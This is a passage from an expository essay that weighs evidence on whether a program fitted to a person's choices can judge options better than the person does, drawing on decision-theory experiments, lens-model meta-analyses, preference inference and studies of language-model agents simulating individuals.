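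Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people want to randomise when an experimenter draws attention to the repetitions, but they deny that this explains ordinary switching. After the repeated choices, their Zurich students saw every pair again and could ask for a free mixture, such as a 75% chance of receiving the first gamble. Students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, but it matched the proportions in their earlier choices only 15% of the time. Chance alone would prevent many matches, since four tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads only 37.5% of the time, so the other counts are stronger evidence. In 61% of the cases where students wanted a mixture, they had earlier given the same answer all four times. In about half of the cases where they had switched earlier, they turned down the mixture and picked one gamble. People were even less inclined to pay to randomise. In a later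 experiment, 165 of 221 people never paid for a coin toss.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) had 900 people set their own mixtures of two gambles and later offered them a choice between the mixture and one of the original gambles. People who wanted the mixture should have kept it, but fewer than 15% of the answers fitted this pattern. About 75% fitted noisy choice, in which people lean towards the same gamble both times. Answers are more likely to fit noisy choice by chance, but Adeney found it significantly more often than random answers would produce it. Adeney concludes that people are probably better served by the option they choose most often, which is close to what Kahneman's program would give them, than by a mixture.

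In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), however, Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise between a fixed option and one that varied in value, and most did so over a very wide range of values. This is hard to explain if people randomise only when they value the options almost equally. Deliberate randomisation therefore seems to be real, but it probably accounts for a minority of the switching when people aren't told that choices are repeated.

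### Letting people correct themselves

One way to find out whether switching is a mistake is to ask the people who do it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered 110 people, mostly students, rules that could choose gambles for them. One rule, consistency, was that anyone who picks one gamble over another should always do so. Of the 110, 85% wanted this rule to choose for them, while 5% wanted its opposite, which would give them whichever gamble they had just rejected. The participants then made a series of choices themselves, and 46% of those who had wanted consistency broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed them each conflict between their choices and the rule, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

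In the 52 conflicts over consistency, people changed their choices to fit the rule 79% of the time, left the conflict alone 13% of the time, and never dropped the rule to keep their choices. This is the most direct evidence that people regard their own switching as a mistake. The result was weaker across all six rules in the experiment, with people changing their choices in 47% of conflicts, dropping the rule in 13% and leaving the conflict alone in 37%.

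People may revise their answers simply because an experimenter has pointed out a conflict. To check for this, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule, comparing each rule with its opposite, which few people have any reason to follow. They found significantly more revision in favour of the sensible rule for only two of the six rules, and consistency was not one of them. However, few people had wanted to follow the opposite of consistency, so the experiment produced only seven conflicts with that opposite rule, three of which ended in choices that fitted it. With so few cases, the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. They also tested one of the two successful rules, that adding a third option should not change someone's preference between the first two, in a new experiment with 451 people. This confirmed the original result,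 though the effect was smaller.

The revisions show that people want to give one answer, but not that a particular answer was right all along. Someone who chose A and then B can become consistent by choosing A twice or B twice. A program that follows the more frequent choice might resolve the conflict differently than the person would. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) instead shows people their own conflicting answers, lets them reconsider, and treats the reconsidered answers as the better guide to what they want.

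A broader criticism is that economists have often counted any departure from the axioms of expected utility theory, the rules it rests on, as an error, even though nobody has to accept those rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, with two gambles that each offer a 20% chance of €30. The first looks better because it has a 42% chance of paying €9, against 38% for the second. But a computer draws a number to decide the payouts, and each gamble pays €30 on a different set of numbers. Whenever the second pays €30, the first pays nothing, so someone who would bitterly regret missing the €30 has a reason to take the second.

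Herweg and colleagues applied a test proposed by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, under which a choice is irrational only if the person would want to change it after understanding the axiom it violates and what that axiom implies. They let people revise all their choices and their views of four axioms. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the axiom.

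This is a serious problem for anyone who equates good evaluation with expected utility, but it weakens Kahneman's premise less. His argument requires only that the same question should get the same answer, and none of the four axioms says this. One is called "consistency", but it concerns two gambles with identical odds. A program could respect Anna's dislike of regret and apply it the same way every time. The criticism would apply to a program whose designers had built in the axioms, because it would treat her regret as an error and ignore it.

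### Whether there is a fixed preference to recover

So far we have assumed that a person has a true value for each option and that her answers scatter around it. Some psychologists think people often have no such value and instead construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, averaging Anna's answers does not bring a program closer to her true value, because she had none before she answered.

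The best-known evidence is preference reversal, a systematic disparity between people's valuations and their choices (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*). Typically, people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. The disparity tends to go in one direction, so averaging more answers does not remove it.

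People also sometimes seem to know that they have not made up their minds. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (2024), Shi, Qiu and colleagues let people either pay a small fee to choose an option themselves or have a computer pick at random for free. A majority knowingly left some choices to the computer, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that people knew they could not decide. The fee makes this less conclusive, since anyone who was nearly indifferent would take the free option to save money. In the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and found that models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. People may have been weighing the patients' features differently from day to day, rather than applying the same weights and making occasional mistakes.

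But people do not construct their preferences from nothing. If they did, it would be very surprising that they gave the same answer to the clear kidney questions at least 99% of the time over two weeks. A reasonable compromise is that people have settled preferences between options that differ greatly and unsettled ones between options that are close. If neither of two close options is better for Anna, switching between them does her no harm, so a more consistent program would not help her. The program can help mainly when options differ moderately, and she has a preference but sometimes chooses against it.

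Even if Anna has no preference until she thinks carefully, a program might predict the considered preference she would reach. This works only if she would reach the same one however the question was worded. Preference reversals give some reason to doubt that, since a program trained on her choices and a program trained on the prices she named could rank the same two gambles in opposite orders. More data would increase each program's confidence in its ranking without showing which ranking was right.

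## Why an equation fitted to a person's judgements can beat the person

Psychologists call the kind of equation that Kahneman cited, fitted to a clinician's own forecasts, a model of the judge. It often forecasts slightly better than the clinician because it removes more noise than insight from the forecasts. It is less clear whether this advantage carries over to evaluation.

### Building the equation

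*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the procedure. A clinician scores a set of patients, each described by the same list of numbers, which psychologists call cues. A linear regression then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the clinician's scores, without using the patients' actual outcomes. The equation can then score new patients in the clinician's place.

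If a tired clinician scores one patient three points too high, the error barely moves the weights in a regression on a hundred patients, because it is unrelated to the cues and other errors go the other way. The equation captures the pattern across all hundred scores and leaves out most of what is peculiar to one. It also loses good hunches. If the clinician knows that high values on two cues together mean something quite different from either alone, a simple weighted sum cannot express that.

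In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed analysing corn judges' opinions in this way. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which formulas generally did better than clinicians, but those formulas were fitted to real outcomes. Goldberg wanted a method for cases where nobody has outcome data. A suicide prevention centre, for example, rarely learns what became of its callers.

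Goldberg tested the method on 861 psychiatric patients with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had collected their personality questionnaires, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each patient from the eleven questionnaire scores. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models fitted to those ratings averaged 0.31, and 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the clinician they were modelled on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

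Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians did better still, at 0.35, and fitting an equation to this average did not improve the result. Averaging removes noise too, and it keeps any insight the clinicians share. Anna would have to average several ratings of her own to do the same for her tastes.

### The lens model equation

Whether the model beats the person depends on four quantities. The lens model equation, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of cues as a lens between a person and the thing they judge, relates them to the person's accuracy:

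rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy | Correlation between the person's judgements and the outcome |
| Rₑ | Predictability | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcome |
| Rₛ | Consistency | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the person's judgements |
| G | Knowledge | Correlation between those two weighted sums |
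| C | Residual correlation | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained |

The model of the judge is the second of the two weighted sums, so its consistency is 1 and it has no residual. Its accuracy is therefore G × Rₑ.

Suppose someone has knowledge of 0.7 and consistency of 0.8, in a setting with predictability of 0.8. If C is zero, she has no valid insight beyond the equation. Her accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.45, and the model's is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If C is 0.4, perhaps because she notices useful things that are not among the cues, her accuracy rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.14, to 0.59, while the model's stays at 0.56. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.31.

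Calling Rₛ "consistency" is slightly misleading, because it falls both when a person is erratic and when she consistently follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum.

### How large the gain is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, people scored 0.55 and the models fitted to their judgements scored 0.64, a gain of 0.09. Accuracy ranged from slightly below zero on some tasks to a perfect 1 on others. The average gain was 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. It was 0.10 when the experimenter gave people the cues and 0.05 when they had to find or estimate the cues.

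These averages only partly support Kahneman's view that noise matters more than bias. The best possible weighted sum of the cues scored 0.79, which was 0.24 more than people scored. Making people perfectly consistent recovers 0.09 of that gap, and the remaining 0.15 comes from giving the cues the wrong weights, which is a form of bias. Consistency helped Goldberg's clinicians even less. They fell 0.18 short of the best weighted sum, which scored 0.46, and the models recovered only 0.03 of that.

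*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers a narrower set of 35 studies and 52 tasks, excluding those in which people received feedback. The average gain was 0.07. Gains on single tasks ranged from −0.19 to 0.73, but the two largest came from one study of eight students and no other exceeded 0.29. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks on which the models did better and 10 on which they did not, but six of the 52 gains round to zero. The models did worst at estimating IQ from inkblot tests. They also did worse than the people they copied at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed and at spotting lies from polygraph records.

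The comparison by type of criterion, meaning the standard that decides whether a judgement was right, matters most for Kahneman's argument.

| Criterion | Tasks | Equations | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, such as a firm's bankruptcy | 33 | 857 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Test score or similar measure | 15 | 177 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Subjective, such as an expert's opinion | 4 | 76 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

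The gain was larger with objective criteria than with subjective ones. Kaufmann and Wittmann had not expected this, because people usually get clearer feedback on objective criteria and so should need less help. Evaluating one's own life is about as subjective as a task can be, so the finding appears to count against Kahneman, but it is fragile. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and 40 of the 76 equations in the subjective group come from a single study of family doctors prescribing antidepressants, where the models did slightly worse than the doctors. Without that study, the average gain in the other three studies is about 0.12, which is larger than for the objective tasks. All four studies also used other people's opinions as criteria, such as professors' ratings of graduate students, and none asked people what was good for themselves.

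In a more recent experiment, reported in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities, without feedback. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city. The curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F, from about 16°F, and by 0.63°F, from about 13°F, for people who could first consult the temperatures of an American city. The gain was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, which people found hardest, and there was no clear gain for American cities.

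The curve works because temperatures change smoothly over the year, so a sudden jump between May and June is probably a slip. But it can't correct a misunderstanding. If someone forgets that the seasons are reversed in Sydney, the curve through her estimates will still peak in July. A program that smooths out Anna's ratings likewise assumes that her tastes are regular.

### How much the weights matter

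Goldberg and others thought the model succeeds because it extracts the person's underlying policy from erratic behaviour. Dawes (1979) tested this explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. If the explanation is right, the person's weights should do better than random weights. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each of five earlier studies, making sure only that every cue counted in the right direction. They also tried weighting every cue equally.

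| Task | Person | Model of the person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

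In these studies, the models fitted to people's judgements beat the people every time, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights beat both. So the people contributed mainly by knowing which cues matter and in which direction. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information.

This helps a forecaster, who needs no particular person's weights, more than it helps a program that evaluates options for someone. Suppose Anna cares twice as much about a flat's size as about its location, and Ben the reverse. If size and location are unrelated, their ratings of many flats will correlate at 0.80, so a program with Ben's weights would serve Anna fairly well. Dawes warns that this agreement depends on the cues not being negatively related, and in real choices they often are. Among flats at the same rent, the larger ones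 tend to be in worse places, so the choice between them depends on the weights. If size and location correlate at −0.5, Anna's and Ben's ratings correlate at only 0.5. At −0.8 their ratings are unrelated, and if the correlation is more negative still, they tend to disagree.

One way to get the weights is to ask people for them. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, recalls helping to choose the family's first car with a magazine's scoring tool. The magazine rated each car for comfort, looks and fuel efficiency, readers set their own weights, and the car with the highest weighted sum won. The tool removes noise from the adding up, the step at which people are weakest. But if a reader sets the weights carelessly, those weights still affect every car's score.

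### Evaluating without an outcome to check

Every result so far depends on having an outcome to compare the judgements with. Karelaia and Hogarth had little choice but to leave out studies without one, because a person's judgements alone reveal only one of the five quantities in the lens model equation, Rₛ. If Anna rates a hundred flats, a regression shows how closely a weighted sum reproduces her ratings, but not her knowledge or her residual correlation. Nobody can therefore tell whether she is the person who scores 0.45 and should give way to the model or the one who scores 0.59 and should not.

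Goldberg recognised the gap but thought it reasonable to assume that what held where outcomes were available would also hold where they were not. That is plausible for the suicide prevention centre, because what happened to each caller is a fact, even though the staff have not learned it. It is much less obvious for how much a flat is worth to Anna, which may not be a fact separate from her evaluation. Kahneman moved from the centre's case to Anna's without giving an argument.

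Some criteria decide by definition whether the model can beat Anna. It never can if her rating on the day counts as correct, as with revealed preference. Using the fitted equation as the standard makes it impossible for her to beat the model.

A more useful standard is the average rating Anna would give a flat if she rated it afresh many times. The studies above do not make this comparison. Suppose that her tastes are steady and her errors are independent, and let t be the correlation between her ratings of the same flats on two occasions. Then one of her ratings has a correlation of √t with her long-run average, and the model has a correlation of Rₛ/√t with it. The model therefore matches her average better than a single rating does whenever Rₛ is greater than t.

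Suppose a model that takes a weighted sum correlates with her ratings at Rₛ = 0.8. If her two sets of ratings correlate at t = 0.7, she scores 0.84 and the model scores 0.96. If they correlate at 0.9, she scores 0.95 and the model scores 0.84, because most of what the model leaves out is a steady part of her taste. Goldberg reports that in many clinical tasks a simple regression predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeat ratings do. Taken literally, this makes Rₛ about equal to t, so the model and the judge would score about the same.

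Anyone could run this test by having people rate the same options twice. It would show whether the program represents Anna's settled view better than she does on a given day, but it would not detect a steady bias, such as a tendency to overrate museums.

Anna's later satisfaction is another possible standard, though she can report it only for the flat she took. Even a crude equation can track people's evaluations of their own lives. Dawes describes a formula for marital happiness, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting, which correlated with people's ratings of their own happiness at 0.40 in one study and 0.81 in another. These correlations don't show that the formula is more accurate than the people, because their ratings were the criterion. But a simple count may change someone's evaluation. One participant in the second study decided to divorce after seeing from her records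 that she was fighting more than loving.

If one option is better than another on every count, we can prefer it without weights or a criterion. Dawes describes a case from the 1970s, when the Denver police wanted a new bullet and the two sides in the dispute argued over particular bullets without separating what a bullet should do from what each one did. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, had policymakers name the qualities that mattered and ballistics experts rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. All sides accepted the winning bullet, which was more likely than the standard one to stop an attacker and less likely to cause injury. Nobody had to show that equal weights were right, because the winning bullet was better than the old one on every count. A program could help Anna in the same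 way by pointing out a flat that is larger, cheaper and better placed than the one she is about to take.

Most choices are harder than that, and the result carries over to them only if three conditions hold. Anna needs a fairly stable preference, which people seem to have when options differ clearly. Her ratings must lean towards what is good for her. Where they differ from the equation's, the differences must be mostly slips. This last condition is harder to meet than it was for the clinicians, who saw the same questionnaire scores as their models. Anna may know that an old friend lives near one of the flats, and unless the program has this information, it will treat a good reason as noise. The closest comparisons in the forecasting studies are experts and people who found their own cues, and models of their judgements did little better than they did.

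## How a program learns what one person values

Anna has never written down her utility function and is unlikely to rate a hundred flats each time she moves, so Kahneman's program would infer her values from her choices. Estimating utilities from choices is routine statistics, but it requires an assumption about how she makes mistakes, and her choices cannot confirm that assumption.

### Estimating a value from choices

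Suppose the program has to work out what an extra room is worth to Anna. It has a record of five choices she made, each between two similar flats, one of which had an extra room and a higher rent. She took the extra room when it added $100, $150 or $250 a month to the rent, and turned it down when it added $200 or $300. No single value explains all five choices, since anyone who would pay $250 should also have paid $200.

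The logit formula from the random utility model gives the probability that Anna takes a room worth v to her at price p as 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − p)/s)), where s sets the size of the noise and is $50 here. For any candidate v, the formula gives the probability of each of the five choices she made. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the v that makes the likelihood largest.

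| Candidate value | Takes at $100 | Takes at $150 | Refuses at $200 | Takes at $250 | Refuses at $300 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.030 |
| $200 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.076 |
| $230 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.088 |
| $300 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.041 |

The likelihood peaks at about $230. A program with that estimate would take the room at $200 and refuse it at $250, overruling Anna both times, though she may have slipped only once. If the slip was her refusal at $200, the room is worth at least $250 to her, and if it was her acceptance at $250, the room is worth at most $200. The estimate falls in between because the record doesn't show which choice was the slip. With only five choices, the standard error is also large, at about $55. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly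 $120 to $340, and halving its width would take about four times as many choices.

A working program would estimate s as well, along with a weight for each attribute of a flat, and would need more data again.

### One person or many

Companies that train AI assistants apply much the same formula to a different kind of record. They ask many people to compare pairs of answers, then fit one function, called a reward model, to all the comparisons. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model describes the preferences of the raters as a group, which may not match those of any individual rater.

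If an extra room is worth $230 to Anna and $70 to Ben, and both face the same offers spread evenly around $150, a single value fitted to their combined choices would be about $150. A program using that value would have Anna refuse a room at $200 and Ben pay for one at $100, leaving both worse off. Adding more of their choices would only narrow the estimate around $150. Kahneman's argument requires a model of one person, which must be fitted to much less data.

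### What behaviour leaves open

The estimate of $230 relies on the logit formula, which assumes that Anna is more likely to take an option the better it is for her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what anyone could infer without such an assumption. They split a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives each action's value to the person in each situation. The planner p turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, the policy π = p(R).

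They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Imagine that Anna watches television until one in the morning every weeknight. She may enjoy it and plan well. She may not care either way and do it by reflex. Or she may hate it and have a planner that reliably picks the worst option. All three explanations predict the same behaviour every night, so watching her for another year would not separate them. (Armstrong and Mindermann in fact give their observer perfect knowledge of the behaviour from the start.)

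Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like the last. If we measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, the absurd ones are among the simplest, because they contain little beyond the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to describe Anna's particular biases. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so an explanation in which she wants the opposite of everything is about as simple as the realistic one. The argument is partly informal, since lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann defend it only for "reasonable" languages.

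They conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the person's goals or mistakes that it cannot get from observation alone. People constantly make these assumptions about each other and often agree. The logit formula is one such assumption, and it amounts to Kahneman's view that error is mostly noise. Where that view is wrong, the program learns the mistake as if it were a preference. If Anna stays up because she always underestimates how tired she will be, the formula implies that she values late television above sleep, and each further night strengthens that conclusion.

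*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit. If two possible preferences call for different actions but would leave exactly the same record, a program that sees only the record is equally likely to pick a given action in either case. Its chances of picking the right action in each case therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one case it picks the wrong action at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help. The result does not rule out learning preferences in general, and asking the person directly might show which preference they hold.

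Economists face the same problem in more ordinary forms. According to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), several standard models of imperfect choice leave a person's preferences ambiguous even when we know what they choose from every possible set of options. If Anna never picks a certain flat, for example, she may dislike it or may never have noticed it.

*Time Will Tell* (2018) proves that response times can replace assumptions about how the noise in a person's choices is distributed. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better. If Anna picks the walk 60% of the time, always slowly, and the museum 40% of the time, always quickly, the walk may often seem slightly better to her and the museum occasionally far better, so that the museum seems better on average. If she picks the walk more often and just as quickly, the walk seems better on average. But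 response times reveal only how good the options seem to her, and she will also choose museums quickly if she always overrates them.

### Showing a program or telling it

Anna could also tell the program what she wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could consult their earlier choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully. Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person, both running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the 13 choices and the other the written instructions. Each person then chose from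 13 new pairs without knowing that these choices would be used to test the agents.

| Lottery pairs | Agent given choices | Agent given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (2 pairs) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard (5 pairs) | 69% | 66% |
| Behavioural (6 pairs) | 70% | 66% |
| All 13 | 74% | 71% |

The percentages are match rates, the share of a person's later choices that the agent predicted correctly. The difference between the agents is small but statistically clear. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%, so most of the agreement came from choices that many people would make. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from hard or behavioural pairs. Two easy choices raised the match rate only to 68%, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

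None of this required a language model. Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility formula with logit errors to each person's 13 choices by maximum likelihood, and it matched 75%, about the same as the agent. This is consistent with the version of Kahneman's remark in which the program works "even without AI".

The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed them matched 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and people's averaged 239. The behavioural pairs tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer the chance of the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. This switch violates expected utility theory. For each such violation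 in a person's first set of choices, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions and are harder to put into words.

The results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were similar, except when a person's instructions and past behaviour pointed to different choices. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. So people who choose a supplier are also choosing, probably without knowing it, how much weight their instructions will get relative to their past behaviour.

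Each person also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. The agent given choices did better for 46% of people, the agent given instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among the about 195 people whose agents did not tie, 56% picked the better one. This is not significantly more than half, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%. With only 13 test questions, luck must often have decided which agent did better, and people could not have predicted that. Still, 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so wrong picks came mainly from wrong expectations. This casts some doubt on the hope that people will find out for themselves which program understands them.

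### What a match rate can show

Neither 74% nor 71% tells us whether an agent chose better than the person. The match rate counts every departure from the person as an error, but Kahneman's program is supposed to depart from her when she slips. Suppose she takes the option she really prefers with probability h, the agent takes it with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

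match rate = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a).

When the match rate is 74% and the person is right 80% of the time, the agent must be right 90% of the time and should replace her. If she is right 95% of the time instead, the agent is right only 77% of the time and should not replace her. The two are equally accurate when she is right about 85% of the time.

Asking people the same questions twice would help show whether an agent is closer to their settled preferences than their own answers are on a given occasion. If each answer reflects a person's settled preference with probability h, two of their answers would agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², and an agent that matched their answers more often than this would be closer. Ellis and Huang did not ask twice, but they took four of the first set's five hard pairs from Agranov and Ortoleva, whose students switched often enough on such pairs to imply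 that two answers from the same student agreed about 66% to 74% of the time. The agent given choices matched 69% of answers on slightly altered versions of such pairs, about as well as a person's own repeat answer, though this is a rough comparison between different groups of people.

### Simulating a named person

Tests of language models that imitate particular people do ask those people the same questions twice. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The same people then answered a long survey of attitudes and a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated these tests. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers in each person's place, without access to that person's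 answers to the questions under test.

| Source of the prediction | Attitudes: same answer | Personality: correlation | Money games: average error, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest or average answer | 59.3% | none | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

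The simulations never predict people's answers as well as the people's own repeat answers do. On attitude questions with ordered answers, the best simulation has a correlation of 0.64 with the person's answers, while the person's two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.76. If the person's views are steady and the errors are independent, one answer from her has a correlation of about 0.87 with what she would say on average, and the simulation's answer has a correlation of about 0.73. So for attitudes, asking her once is better than asking her simulation. People may remember some of their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are, but the gap between them and the simulations is fairly wide.

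The money games, such as one where a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else, come closest to evaluating outcomes, since people choose between real results. In these games the interviews and surveys did not help, and the simulations that worked from a prompt did only about as well as predicting the group average for everyone. The simulated players too strongly favoured whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

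An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85% accuracy. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), that figure is the program's rate of matching people's answers divided by the rate at which people match their own, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were the same. In the newer results, the same ratio is 72.8/79.5, or 92%. But guessing the most common answer for everyone, which uses no information about the individual, scores 59.3/79.5, or 75%.

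Low average error can mislead in the same way. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested language models that infer personality from a person's writing and found that many of them stayed close to the population average. Such a program can look accurate overall but be wrong about unusual people. Park and colleagues checked for this by also simulating a generic person. The simulation based on a person's demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time, so the model was using what it had learned about the individual.

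Removing 80% of the interview lowered the program's accuracy on attitudes only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Data from other people also helped, but mostly in combination with data about the individual. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy with each person's interview and survey, and 62.2% with only demographics.

### Checking a program's ranking

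Match rates describe a program's average performance. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) ask what would let a person verify exactly whether a program's preferences are the same as hers. In their model, the program may rank the options differently than she does, and it may also misunderstand which options are available. When she offers it a set of options S, it interprets the set as I(S) and recommends its highest-ranked option in I(S).

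A shared ranking is therefore not enough. To adapt one of their examples, suppose Anna and her program both rank a walk above a museum and a museum above the cinema, but the program takes "walk" to mean the museum, "museum" to mean the cinema and "cinema" to mean the walk. Asked to choose between the walk and the museum, it compares the museum with the cinema and recommends the museum, although Anna prefers the walk. Asked to choose between the museum and the cinema, it recommends the walk, which is not one of the options.

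Kops and Tsakas add conditions on I one at a time.

| Condition | What it requires | What Anna can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T) | Some of the program's ranking, but often not all |
| Double monotonicity | I(S) is part of I(T) exactly when S is part of T | The whole ranking, and how the program reads each option |
| Double monotonicity and idempotence | Also, interpreting a set twice gives the same result as interpreting it once | The whole ranking, and that the program reads every option correctly |

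With monotonicity alone, every recommendation could suit Anna even if the ranking behind them differs from hers. Under double monotonicity, the only possible misreading is a swap of labels like the one in the example, which she can detect by offering the options one at a time. Idempotence rules out the swap. The program's choices then obey the weak axiom of revealed preference, so if it ever recommends the walk when the museum is available, it never recommends the museum when the walk is available. She could recover its full ranking by repeatedly asking for the best option and removing it.

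A program can meet all these conditions and still disagree with Anna, for example by ranking the cinema first and the walk last. Its recommendations will match her preferences in every case only if it reads the options correctly and ranks them as she does. The conditions only make it possible to check the ranking, and for that Anna needs a fixed ranking of her own, which she may not have for options she values about equally. The model also assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same question. Kops and Tsakas leave the study of programs with varying answers to later work.

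### Learning from experience instead of choices

All of these methods treat what Anna chooses or says as the evidence of what is good for her. Kahneman had long argued for another kind of evidence. In a 1997 paper with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, he distinguished decision utility, the value that a person's choices imply, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain that the person actually feels. If u(t) is how good or bad life feels at moment t, the experienced utility of a period is the total over that period:

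total utility = ∫ u(t) dt.

People do not remember this total accurately. They tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. For example, a medical procedure might cause pain of 6, 8 and 7 out of 10 in three successive minutes. The total is 21, and the average of the peak and the end is 7.5. Adding a fourth minute at 3 raises the total to 24 but lowers the average of the peak and the end to 5.5. The patient would probably remember the longer procedure as less unpleasant and choose it again. A program that learned from such choices would recommend the longer procedure, while one that learned from reports during the procedure would recommend the shorter.

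Kahneman's argument needs a standard that a person's own choices can fail to meet, and experienced utility provides one. But Kahneman and his co-authors accepted that someone must first make a separate value judgement that feelings are the right criterion for the case at hand. A painter might prefer years of miserable work to a pleasant life without painting, and no record of the painter's moods would show that this was a mistake.

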